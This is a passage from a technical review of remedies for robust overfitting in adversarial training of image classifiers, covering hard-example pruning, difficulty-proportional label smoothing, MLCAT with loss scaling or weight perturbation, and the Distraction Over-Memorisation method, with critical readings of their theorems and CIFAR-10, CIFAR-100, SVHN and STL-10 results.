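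### A model with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a simplified problem in which a linear classifier separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The problem has three kinds of feature. A robust feature indicates the right class even after an attack, while a non-robust feature does so only when there is no attack. Only hard examples have a memorisation feature, which represents whatever lets the network recognise a particular training image.

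| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (x₀) | N(ηy, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (x₁ to x_d) | N(βηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) |
| Memorisation (x_{d+1}) | 0 | N(ηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) |

N(μ, 1) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can shift every feature by ε, where βη < ε < η. This is enough to reverse the average direction of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard training examples, the other two weights are:

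$$w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{d+1}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the robust feature gets a weight of 0.97 and the memorisation feature 0.24.

Theorem 6 states that both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples fall as n increases. Theorem 7 states that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. If normal examples are common enough, the gain in clean accuracy outweighs the loss. The model then reproduces the pruning result, where hard examples improved clean accuracy and reduced robustness.

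However, Theorem 7 mostly restates its assumption about robustness. By definition, hard examples have no robust feature, and their memorisation feature is assumed to resist attack on training images but not on new ones. A classifier that relies on that feature must therefore be easy to attack on new hard examples.

Theorem 6 is less obvious, but it depends on the classifier having a non-zero bias b, a constant that favours one class. The proof gives the robust accuracy on normal examples as:

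$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\eta-\varepsilon+\frac{b}{w_0}\right)+\Phi\left(\eta-\varepsilon-\frac{b}{w_0}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hard examples matter here only because they reduce w₀, which makes the bias relatively more important. If b is zero, the accuracy is Φ(η − ε), however many hard examples the training set contains. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so the problem gives no reason for a bias.

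Even with a bias, hard examples can have a tiny effect. If η − ε = 1 and b = 0.5, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy from 81.2% to 81.1%. The theorem therefore does little to explain why pruning helps.

Lee and colleagues defend their assumption with the include-or-exclude test. They argue that if hard images had robust features, a network trained on the other images would recognise some of them under attack. If the images had only non-robust features, adversarial training could not fit them. But an image can have robust features that point to the wrong class, like the plate that resembles an apple in Xu and colleagues' experiments, or robust features that no other training image shares. A network would have to memorise either kind of image and would fail on it if it were left out of training. The test therefore supports the claim that networks memorise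 hard images, but it does not show that those images lack robust features.

Liu, Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a linear model with no memorisation feature. In their model, hard examples belong to groups whose two classes lie closer together, and a classifier trained only on such a group has a higher robust error than one trained only on an easier group. This comparison does not prove that adding hard examples to easy ones does harm.

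For neural networks, they derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. The bound rises as the network fits harder examples. A network with a larger constant can be more vulnerable to attack, but is not necessarily so.

### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Pruning requires a cutoff between hard and normal examples, and the best cutoff varies with the dataset and budget. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS) avoids choosing one by keeping every image and giving harder images softer labels. Training proceeds normally for 90 epochs while the algorithm records the 0-1 losses. It then rescales the difficulty scores so that the easiest image has a score s of 0 and the hardest has 1, and computes the target probability for the true class:

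$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The true class of image i gets probability λ_i, and each of the other C − 1 classes gets an equal share of the rest, (1 − λ_i)/(C − 1). Adversarial training then continues with these targets in place of one-hot labels. The setting λ is the true-class probability for the hardest image and is 0.5 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

An image with a rescaled difficulty of 0.7 gets a target of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 for its true class and 0.35/9, or about 0.039, for each of the nine other classes. The cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches this target, so training does not push the network's confidence in the true class above 65%. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, while the hardest gets 0.5 for the true class and about 0.056 for each other class. Most images receive little smoothing, and the average true-class target is 0.897.

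Lee and colleagues justify the proportional rule with Theorem 9. They give each example a robust coefficient α and a memorisation coefficient γ. Harder examples have a lower α and a higher γ. Under the theorem, the best λ_i for each example is proportional to its α.

The proof supports a sharp cutoff rather than gradual smoothing. It maximises the difference between the robust and memorisation weights, which is a sum in which each λ_i is multiplied by α_i − γ_i. Since each λ_i must lie between 0.5 and 1, the best choice is 1 if α_i is larger than γ_i and 0.5 if it is smaller. With two classes, a target of 0.5 contains no information about the label, so choosing it is much like pruning the example. The case for gradual smoothing therefore rests on the experiments and on the difficulty of finding the right cutoff.

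### Results against pruning and uniform smoothing

Lee and colleagues compared the remedies on four datasets, including STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Pruning removed the hardest 10% of training examples. On average, uniform smoothing smoothed labels about as much as DPLS on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but more on SVHN and less on CIFAR-100. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under A³, for PGD training with a budget of 8/255.

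| Dataset | Plain PGD training | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19% / 51.80% | 86.44% / 52.56% | 86.96% / 51.99% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88% / 27.36% | 62.28% / 28.05% | 63.02% / 27.67% | 62.95% / 29.33% |
| SVHN | 92.96% / 35.20% | 92.68% / 40.87% | 92.65% / 38.44% | 92.94% / 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 66.95% / 33.12% | 66.75% / 33.15% | 66.90% / 32.05% | 66.16% / 34.75% |

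DPLS gave the highest robust accuracy on every dataset, with almost no loss of clean accuracy except on STL-10. It also gave the highest robust accuracy when combined with TRADES, though the gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 54.08% to 55.19%. Uniform smoothing with the same average amount of smoothing gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so the choice of which labels to soften mattered.

The SVHN result is less convincing. DPLS reached 76.53% under PGD but only 42.01% under A³, which means much of the robustness measured under PGD was not real. The baseline was also weak, since Dong and colleagues reported 46.61% under AutoAttack for plain PGD training of a smaller network on SVHN, more than DPLS achieved.

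The gain on CIFAR-10 also held under other attacks. Under RayS, a gradient-free attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 62.14% with DPLS and 61.13% without it. Under an ensemble of attacks related to AutoAttack, it was 54.07% with DPLS and 51.93% without it. Robust accuracy rose more on the five hard classes (from 35.98% to 39.44%) than on the five easy ones (from 67.62% to 68.66%), so DPLS does not work by sacrificing accuracy on hard classes.

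Further experiments show which parts of the method matter:

- **The difficulty score.** With PGD training, scores based on cross-entropy, on the distance between the output and the one-hot label, or on a naturally trained model gave between 52.73% and 53.38%. All improved on the baseline, but none matched the 54.03% from the 0-1 loss.
- **When scoring stops.** Using only the first 50 epochs gave 54.05%, and even 10 epochs gave 53.34%, although clean accuracy then fell to 84.13%.
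- **The amount of smoothing.** Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 raised robust accuracy to 54.29% and cost about a point of clean accuracy.
- **Weighting instead of smoothing.** Reducing the loss weight of each example in proportion to its difficulty, with one-hot labels, gave 53.20% robust and 86.10% clean accuracy.

The weighting result suggests that more than half of the improvement comes from reducing the influence of hard examples, and the rest from the softer targets.

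### Comparison and combination with other methods

Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS with earlier soft-target methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
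| DPLS | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |
| DPLS with weight averaging | 87.14% | 60.07% | 55.91% |

Under A³, DPLS alone scored half a point higher than distillation with weight averaging, but its clean accuracy was 2 points lower. When both methods used weight averaging, DPLS led by 2.4 points. There is no result for weight averaging alone, so its share of the combined gain is unclear. The baseline for plain PGD training also seems to have been reused from the previous comparison, since its figures are identical even though those runs lasted 110 epochs and these lasted 200.

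DPLS produced smaller gains when added to stronger methods. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, robust accuracy rose from 55.54% to 56.09%. With a method that used a million extra generated images, it rose from 57.26% to 57.81%. Lee and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

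Reducing the influence of hard examples can also help in shorter training. Liu, Huang and colleagues weighted each image by the probability the network gave its true class under attack. In a fast version of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%, and softer targets based on past predictions raised it to 51.17%. When Lee and colleagues applied the same weighting to ordinary PGD training, however, clean accuracy fell to 25.91%. Early in training, the weights may so strongly favour images the network already classifies correctly that it never learns the rest.

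### Other work on pruning and difficulty

An earlier study, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), also attributes robust overfitting to what it calls low-quality training examples. Training on the higher-quality half of the data produced almost no robust overfitting, and including more low-quality examples made the overfitting worse. The paper suggests that the network forgets robust features while learning these examples. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) instead prunes examples by their loss to shorten training, and finds that the choice of examples to prune can favour robust accuracy.

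Some methods treat hard examples differently without reducing their influence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2023) applies stronger regularisation to examples that are more vulnerable to attack, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy. This suggests that vulnerable examples can be useful with a suitable loss. It does not contradict the case for softer labels, because extra regularisation is not the same as pressing the network to fit the label.

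The benefit of pruning may also disappear with more data. *PUMA* (2024) studied the large training sets, supplemented with synthetic images, that many of the most robust networks use. Pruning hard examples from these sets lowered clean accuracy and no longer improved robustness. Hard examples may therefore be harmful mainly when the training set contains too few similar images for the network to learn from them without memorising them.

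## Small-loss examples and the minimum-loss constraint

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to large-loss examples, which the network struggles to fit. Yu and colleagues instead argue that some training examples become too easy for the network even after an attack, and that further training on them lowers robustness on new images. Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), intervenes whenever an example's adversarial loss falls below a threshold.

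### Training losses at different budgets

Yu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255, and tested each network at the budget it was trained with. With small budgets, robust accuracy did not decline late in training, and most training examples had a small adversarial loss. With large budgets, robust accuracy declined, and the training set contained many examples with small losses and many with large losses. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a wider network, and under ℓ2 attacks.

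These distributions suggest two opposite explanations for the overfitting. Large-loss examples could be the cause, since they are common only when the network overfits. But a strong attack should produce large losses, so the cause might instead be the small-loss examples, which the attack has failed to make difficult. A small loss cannot be harmful in itself, since the networks trained with small budgets had mostly small losses and did not overfit.

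The effect of the budget is also less clear-cut than this comparison suggests. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* describes overfitting at 2/255 as less pronounced, not absent. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, report that as the budget increases, overfitting first grows and then shrinks. They reason that a very large budget keeps the network from becoming robust even on its training images.

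### Removing examples by their loss

To decide between the two explanations, Yu and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 and removed examples from training according to their loss. Removing the large-loss examples still left a substantial decline in robust test accuracy, while removing the small-loss examples eliminated the decline. Both results also held on the other datasets and with the wider network.

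Yu and colleagues removed small-loss examples from the start of training, but waited until about epoch 100 to remove large-loss ones, to keep training stable. An untrained ten-class network has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, so removing large-loss examples from the start could leave it with almost nothing to learn from. This difference in timing means the two experiments do not match exactly. In the 2023 follow-up, however, Yu and colleagues waited until epoch 100 to remove examples with a loss below 1.7, and this also greatly reduced overfitting, so early removal is not necessary for the effect.

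More seriously, the 2022 paper does not name the attack used to produce these curves. It was probably PGD, which is usual for such curves. Removing an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and GAIRAT showed that very small weights can make PGD overestimate robustness. The curves therefore cannot establish that removal preserves robustness under stronger attacks.

Removing large-loss examples also shrinks the training set, which could itself increase overfitting and hide any benefit of removing them. The experiment shows that the decline can occur without large-loss examples, but they could still contribute to it when present.

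The set of small-loss examples also changes during training. Yu and colleagues describe removal as a special case of MLCAT, which checks each example's loss every time it appears in a batch. An image can therefore leave training when its loss falls below the threshold and return when its loss rises again. This prevents the network from fitting any image much beyond the threshold. The experiment is evidence that fitting images too closely does harm, not that certain images are harmful at any loss.

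Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss examples into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and those whose loss became small only afterwards. The second group are the transformed examples, which Lin and colleagues later examined in natural training too. Yu and colleagues removed each group separately and found that the transformed examples caused most of the overfitting. They suggest that attacks on these images become relatively weaker as the network becomes more robust. The transformed examples had larger losses earlier in training, so a small loss does not necessarily mean that an example was easy from the start, which matters for the conflict with the hard-example account.

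### The general algorithm

Removing small-loss examples wastes training data, so MLCAT keeps them and raises their loss instead. For each batch of m images, it generates adversarial examples in the usual way and computes their losses ℓᵢ. It then updates the network using the average of the adjusted losses:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde{\ell}_i,\qquad
\tilde{\ell}_i=\begin{cases}\ell_i & \text{if } \ell_i\ge \ell_{\min}\\[2pt] S_i & \text{if } \ell_i<\ell_{\min}\end{cases}$$

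Here ℓ_min is the threshold and Sᵢ is the replacement loss. Setting Sᵢ equal to ℓᵢ gives plain adversarial training, and setting it to zero removes the small-loss examples. The threshold controls how many examples the method affects, from none at zero to all at infinity.

Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and at 4.0 on CIFAR-100. At each threshold, the true class has about twice the probability it would have under an even guess, so an example can count as small-loss while the network still misclassifies it. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class has 0.6, the loss is 1.2, which is below the 1.5 threshold.

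### Loss scaling

The simpler version of MLCAT multiplies each small loss by ℓ_min/ℓᵢ, which raises it exactly to the threshold. The multiplier has to stay fixed when the algorithm computes the gradient, since otherwise the adjusted loss would be a constant with no gradient at all. The gradient with respect to the weights θ is then:

$$\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\nabla_\theta \ell_i=\ell_{\min}\nabla_\theta \ln \ell_i$$

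The reported loss goes up, but the update pushes the network even harder to fit the example. The multiplier is 7.5 for a loss of 0.2 and 150 for a loss of 0.01.

In ordinary cross-entropy training, an example's gradient shrinks as the network fits it. At a loss of 0.01, the gradient on the true class's logit is only about 0.01 in size, but loss scaling increases it to about 1.5. The scaled gradient stays large because, as the right-hand side of the equation shows, the update lowers the logarithm of the loss, which decreases without bound as the loss approaches zero.

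Yu and colleagues liken loss scaling to raising the learning rate for small-loss examples, which they say prevents the network from fitting them. Large updates might keep the network from settling, but the method does not enforce a minimum loss. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling the loss makes a network more sensitive to attacks that rescale its logits, and say they designed the loss-scaling version only to test the cause of robust overfitting.

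### Adversarial weight perturbation

The other version of MLCAT adapts a method from Wu, Xia and Wang's *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). They noticed that a network's loss became more sensitive to small changes in its weights as robust overfitting developed. Before robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, moving the weights in a random direction changed the adversarial loss only slightly. Afterwards, the same kind of change raised it more sharply, while the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew to 41 points.

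Adversarial weight perturbation makes the network robust to changes in its weights as well as its inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The perturbation v changes the weights used for every example, unlike an input perturbation δᵢ, which changes a single image. The set 𝒱 limits the size of v in each layer to a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. The limit must be relative because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output of many networks unchanged. A fixed limit would treat these equivalent networks differently.

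Each update has four steps:

1. Generate adversarial images from the current batch.
2. Compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the training gradient at these shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply the training gradient to the original weights.

The procedure favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It added about 8% to training time with one perturbation step per batch. With γ = 0.005, it raised peak accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from 52.79% to 55.39%. Random weight changes of the same size gave almost no improvement. When Wu and colleagues increased γ to 0.02, the loss became even less sensitive to weight changes, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Flattening the loss helps only while the network can still learn the task.

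MLCAT changes how the method chooses the direction of the shift. Yu and colleagues include only the small-loss examples:

$$v=\gamma\,\|\theta\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\ell_i\le\ell_{\min}]\,\ell_i$$

The indicator 𝟏 equals 1 for a small-loss example and 0 otherwise. The replacement loss Sᵢ is the example's loss at the shifted weights θ + v. Some examples may stay below the threshold after the shift, because the same v is used for the whole batch.

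### A batch of four examples

The table applies each method to an invented batch with a threshold of 1.5. The losses under weight perturbation are illustrative, since the real values would depend on the network.

| Example | True-class probability | Original loss | After removal | After loss scaling | After weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
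| C | 0.17 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.07 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.55 |

Loss scaling multiplies A's gradient by 7.5 and B's by 1.5. Weight perturbation raises both losses by changing the network, and both remain below the threshold. The table keeps the original losses for C and D, as the general algorithm does. In a companion paper, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) compute the training gradient for the whole batch at the shifted weights, so the losses of C and D could change too.

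In this batch, the threshold also changes the direction of the shift. The size of the gradient on the true class's logit is one minus the true-class probability, or 0.18 for A, 0.63 for B, 0.83 for C and 0.93 for D. By this rough measure, C and D contribute 68% of the total in ordinary weight perturbation. MLCAT excludes them but keeps the shift the same length, so the whole shift goes towards raising the losses of A and B.

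### Results on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs and averaged five runs. The table gives their results for the PreAct ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.11% | 84.72% | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
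| MLCAT with loss scaling | 78.73% | 79.48% | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 84.10% | 84.77% | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Most of loss scaling's apparent gain under PGD-20 is false robustness. Under that attack, it raises the peak by 4.6 points and reduces the gap from 7.86 points to 0.03. Under AutoAttack, its best checkpoint is almost 20 points below the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training, and 14 points below even the overfitted final one.

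Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to the sensitivity to logit scaling they had expected. They do not report separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks, which would have helped test that explanation. Loss scaling also failed more obviously on CIFAR-100, where its best accuracy even under PGD-20 was 20.09%, compared with 28.01% for plain adversarial training.

Loss scaling's low robustness makes it a weaker test of what causes robust overfitting. The network never gets above 28.12% robust accuracy, so it has much less to lose, and its small gap under AutoAttack (1.19 points) doesn't show that the method removed the cause of the decline. Yu and colleagues count that gap as evidence that loss scaling eliminates robust overfitting.

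Weight perturbation provides better evidence because its robustness gains remain under AutoAttack. It raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 8.2 at the last, leaving a gap of only 0.38 points between the two. PGD-20 still overstates the gain at the best checkpoint, at 6.2 points. On a wide residual network, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 52.13% to 54.65% at the best checkpoint and from 46.09% to 54.56% at the last.

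Hameed and Buesser confirmed the robustness result in five runs of their own, with AutoAttack accuracy of 50.43% at the best checkpoint and 49.96% at the last. The method also worked on SVHN, where temporal ensembling had failed in their experiments. On that dataset, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.59% to 51.60% at the best checkpoint and from 39.97% to 49.20% at the last.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, weight perturbation finished with a clean accuracy of 81.78%, compared with 84.37% for plain adversarial training, whereas Yu and colleagues had found no drop. In the 2023 follow-up, Yu and colleagues obtained 82.26% with weight perturbation and 84.11% without it. Weight perturbation therefore probably lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points relative to the final checkpoint of plain adversarial training, but by almost nothing relative to its best checkpoint.

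Hameed and Buesser also checked whether weight perturbation limits how closely the network fits its training set. By the end of plain adversarial training, more than 40% of training examples had a loss below 0.5, compared with about 20% under weight perturbation. The average true-class probability stayed near 0.4. Adding temporal ensembling barely changed robust accuracy, which suggests that it and weight perturbation mostly address the same problem.

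### What the loss threshold adds

Weight perturbation already reduces robust overfitting without a threshold, so its success in MLCAT isn't by itself evidence that small-loss examples cause the overfitting. The comparison with the original method shows the threshold's effect more directly. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Without threshold, best | Without threshold, last | With threshold, best | With threshold, last |
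|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 2022 paper | 49.94% | 49.69% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| ResNet-18, 2023 follow-up | 50.12% | 49.85% | 50.54% | 50.46% |
| WRN-34-10, 2023 follow-up | 53.07% | 52.49% | 54.73% | 54.61% |

On ResNet-18, the threshold adds 0.4 to 0.8 points. Ordinary weight perturbation accounts for 7.6 of the 8.2 points that MLCAT gains at the last checkpoint in the 2022 paper. On the wider network, the threshold adds about 2 points at both checkpoints. In the follow-up, networks with a threshold also had clean accuracy 0.6 to 2 points higher than those without one.

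In the companion paper, Yu and colleagues tested the causal claim more specifically by perturbing the weights to raise the loss of one group of examples at a time. Targeting small-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, while targeting large-loss examples did not and made the network less robust. They also varied the threshold between zero, which gives plain adversarial training, and infinity, which gives ordinary weight perturbation. Robust accuracy was highest at a threshold of 1.7.

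This comparison is informative because it changes only the group that the intervention targets. However, Yu and colleagues measured both results under PGD-20, which makes the threshold look more useful than AutoAttack does. In the 2022 comparison on ResNet-18, the threshold's advantage at the best checkpoint was 2.9 points under PGD-20 and 0.8 under AutoAttack.

When Yu and colleagues reversed both versions of MLCAT to lower the loss of small-loss examples instead of raising it, robust overfitting remained and robust accuracy fell. Raising the loss too aggressively, with thresholds above 1.5, also reduced robust accuracy and caused some training runs to collapse.

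### Strengthening the attack on small-loss examples

In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues tested whether the natural images or their perturbations were responsible for robust overfitting. From epoch 100, they either removed the small-loss examples completely or removed only the perturbations and trained on the natural images. Removing the examples completely greatly reduced robust overfitting, but it remained severe when they removed only the perturbations. They concluded that the natural images induce the overfitting.

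The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Training on natural images does not train a network to resist attacks on them, and this alone can reduce robustness. The two declines may have different causes even if they look alike.

A further experiment kept the small-loss examples but varied the attack budget on them between 0 and 24/255, leaving the other examples at the usual 8/255. The network overfitted less as the attack on the small-loss examples grew stronger, and above about 16/255 its robust accuracy hardly declined. The same images did little harm once the attack made them difficult again, which is consistent with the idea that the harm depends on how closely the network fits an example.

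However, stronger attacks are a less effective remedy than weight perturbation. With the setting Yu and colleagues chose for their main comparison, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.09% to 49.37% at the best checkpoint and from 42.01% to 45.97% at the last, leaving a gap of 3.4 points between the two checkpoints. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 82.31% to 77.68%. Larger budgets narrowed the gap further but eventually lowered robust accuracy at the standard budget, so the setting that best prevented overfitting did not produce the most robust network.

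## Over-memorisation and the Distraction Over-Memorisation framework

Yu and colleagues studied small-loss examples only in multi-step adversarial training. Lin and colleagues asked whether fitting some examples too closely also explains natural and catastrophic overfitting. They propose a common cause, over-memorisation, in which a network suddenly becomes highly confident on certain training examples, stays confident after those examples are removed from the training set, and generalises worse. Their remedy, Distraction Over-Memorisation (DOM), starts partway through training and either removes the examples the network fits well or alters them so that the network fits them less well.

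Most earlier remedies dealt with one kind of overfitting, and Lin and colleagues point out that such remedies usually do little for the other kinds. Ge (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, had already aimed to reduce robust and catastrophic overfitting together by changing how training uses individual examples. Lin and colleagues add the claim that natural overfitting belongs with these two.

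### Removing confident examples from natural training

Lin and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs without any attack, lowering the learning rate at epochs 150 and 225. Shortly after the first drop, the share of training examples with a loss below 0.2 suddenly rose by 20%, just as the network began to do noticeably better on training images than on test images. To test whether the two changes were connected, they removed the small-loss examples from training after the first drop.

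They also separately removed the original small-loss examples, which already had a small loss in the network saved at epoch 150, and the transformed examples, which reached a small loss only later.

| Small-loss examples removed after epoch 150 | Final figure |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84% |
| All | 4.63% |
| Original only | 5.57% |
| Transformed only | 4.42% |

Removing the transformed examples helped most, and removing the original ones made results worse. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on transformed examples causes most of the overfitting, as Yu and colleagues had found in adversarial training.

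The paper's text describes these four figures as generalisation gaps, meaning differences between training and test performance, but its main results list two of them, 4.84% and 4.63%, as test errors at the final checkpoint. The gap equals the test error if a network makes no mistakes on its training set. However, a network that has stopped training on some images might misclassify a few of them, which would make the gap smaller. Since the two figures match the listed test errors to two decimal places, they are almost certainly test errors. The other two, 5.57% and 4.42%, do not appear in the main results but presumably measure the same thing.

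The differences in test errors are small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so removing all the small-loss examples reduced the number of errors by 21, and removing only the transformed ones reduced it by 42. Lin and colleagues call the first result a 4% improvement, which is relative to the original error. That improvement is about two standard errors, given the variation across their three runs. They don't report the variation for the runs that removed one group.

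There is also little decline to explain. Without any removal, the network's final test error was only 0.14 percentage points above its lowest value during training, 4.70%. In the same paper, the accuracy of plain multi-step adversarial training under PGD-20 fell by about 7 points.

Removing original examples may do harm simply because it shrinks the training set. Lin and colleagues do not report removing equal numbers of random images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of which images they removed from the effect of how many. Removing the original examples raised the error by 0.73 points and removing the transformed ones lowered it by 0.42, so removing both should give an error of about 5.15% if the effects were independent. The actual error was 4.63%, so removing the original examples apparently does little harm once the transformed ones are gone.

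### Confidence that persists after removal

Persistence is the part of the definition that most resembles memory. After Lin and colleagues removed all the small-loss examples, they kept measuring the network's loss on them. The loss on the transformed examples rose by only 0.01, much less than the loss on the original ones did. For an example with a loss of 0.10, that increase would lower the true-class probability from 0.905 to 0.896.

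Lin and colleagues interpret this as unusually strong memorisation of the transformed examples. But a network can also stay confident on an image removed from training because it learns the same features from the remaining images. The transformed examples took longer to learn than the original ones, so they may share more features with the harder images that stayed in training. In that case, the shared features would keep their loss low, rather than memorisation.

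Feldman's leave-one-out test could distinguish these explanations, but this experiment does not replicate it because the network had already trained on every example for 150 epochs. The lower learning rate after epoch 150 also limited how much the network could forget, although this cannot explain why it forgot the original examples faster.

### Natural and adversarial losses move together

In both multi-step and single-step adversarial training, Lin and colleagues saw a similar jump in the share of adversarial examples with a small loss when overfitting began. The share of natural examples with a small loss jumped too, even though PGD training and RS-FGSM never train on natural examples.

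Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by natural loss and divided them into ten equal groups, then did the same by adversarial loss. The groups with the most confident predictions overlapped by 90%, whereas unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%. They repeated the comparison with TRADES, which does train on natural examples, and found the same tendency. This check appears in the conference version of the paper but not in the first preprint.

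Some of the overlap is unavoidable because an attack looks for a perturbation that raises the loss, so an image with a small loss under attack will nearly always have a small loss without one. DOM relies on the converse, that a small natural loss indicates a small adversarial loss. To test this, Lin and colleagues split the images at a natural loss of 1.5 and found clearly different average adversarial losses in the two groups. There could still be many exceptions within each group, however, and the 90% figure describes the images classified most confidently, not those near the threshold.

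The evidence for over-memorisation in adversarial training is also less complete. Lin and colleagues report the persistence test and the separate removal of original and transformed examples only for natural training. For robust and catastrophic overfitting, they rely on the jump in confidence and on whether DOM improves the final network.

### The algorithm

DOM begins with a warm-up of ordinary training. The warm-up lasts until the learning rate first drops, at epoch 150 in natural training and epoch 100 in PGD training. For RS-FGSM, where the learning rate rises and falls gradually, it lasts for half of the run. After the warm-up, DOM computes the natural loss of every image in each batch and selects the images whose loss is below a fixed threshold T. It uses the natural loss even when the network trains on adversarial examples.

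The removal version leaves the selected images out of the update. In adversarial training, the batch loss becomes:

$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)>T\big]\;L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The indicator 𝟏 depends on the natural image, but it multiplies the loss on the adversarial image. DOM recomputes the indicator each time an image appears, so an image can return to training if its natural loss rises above T.

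Lin and colleagues use this to justify removing all small-loss examples without identifying which ones the network has over-memorised. They expect the loss on normally learned examples to rise until those examples re-enter training, and over-memorised examples to stay below the threshold and so remain excluded.

The augmentation version keeps every image but changes the selected ones. It uses one of two existing techniques:

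- **AugMix** applies several short chains of random operations, such as rotations and changes of contrast, and blends the results with the original image.
- **RandAugment** applies a few operations chosen at random from a fixed list, all at the same strength.

DOM augments a selected image and checks the natural loss of the result. If the loss is above T, training uses the augmented image. Otherwise DOM tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. If every attempt fails, it falls back on a blend of the original image x and an augmented version A(x):

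$$\tilde{x}=(1-\beta)\,x+\beta\,A(x)$$

Here β is the augmentation strength. In adversarial training, the attack then perturbs the resulting image as usual. This repeated search is similar to Yu and colleagues' use of stronger attacks on small-loss examples in that both look for a version of the image that is difficult for the network, but DOM tries random changes instead of following a gradient.

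The table shows both versions applied to an invented CIFAR-10 batch, with the settings for PGD training with AugMix (a threshold of 1.5, two attempts and a strength of 50%).

| Image | True-class probability | Natural loss | Adversarial loss | Removal version | Loss after each augmentation | Augmentation version trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.9 | Removed | 0.3, 0.6 | Half-and-half blend |
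| B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.8 | Removed | 1.1, 1.7 | Second augmented image |
| C | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.2 | Removed | 1.6 | First augmented image |
| D | 0.15 | 1.90 | 2.6 | Kept | – | Original image |

The removal version trains only on D. It drops B and C even though the attack had raised their losses well above 1.5. MLCAT, a method by Yu and colleagues, uses the same threshold on CIFAR-10 but compares it with the adversarial loss, so it would select only A.

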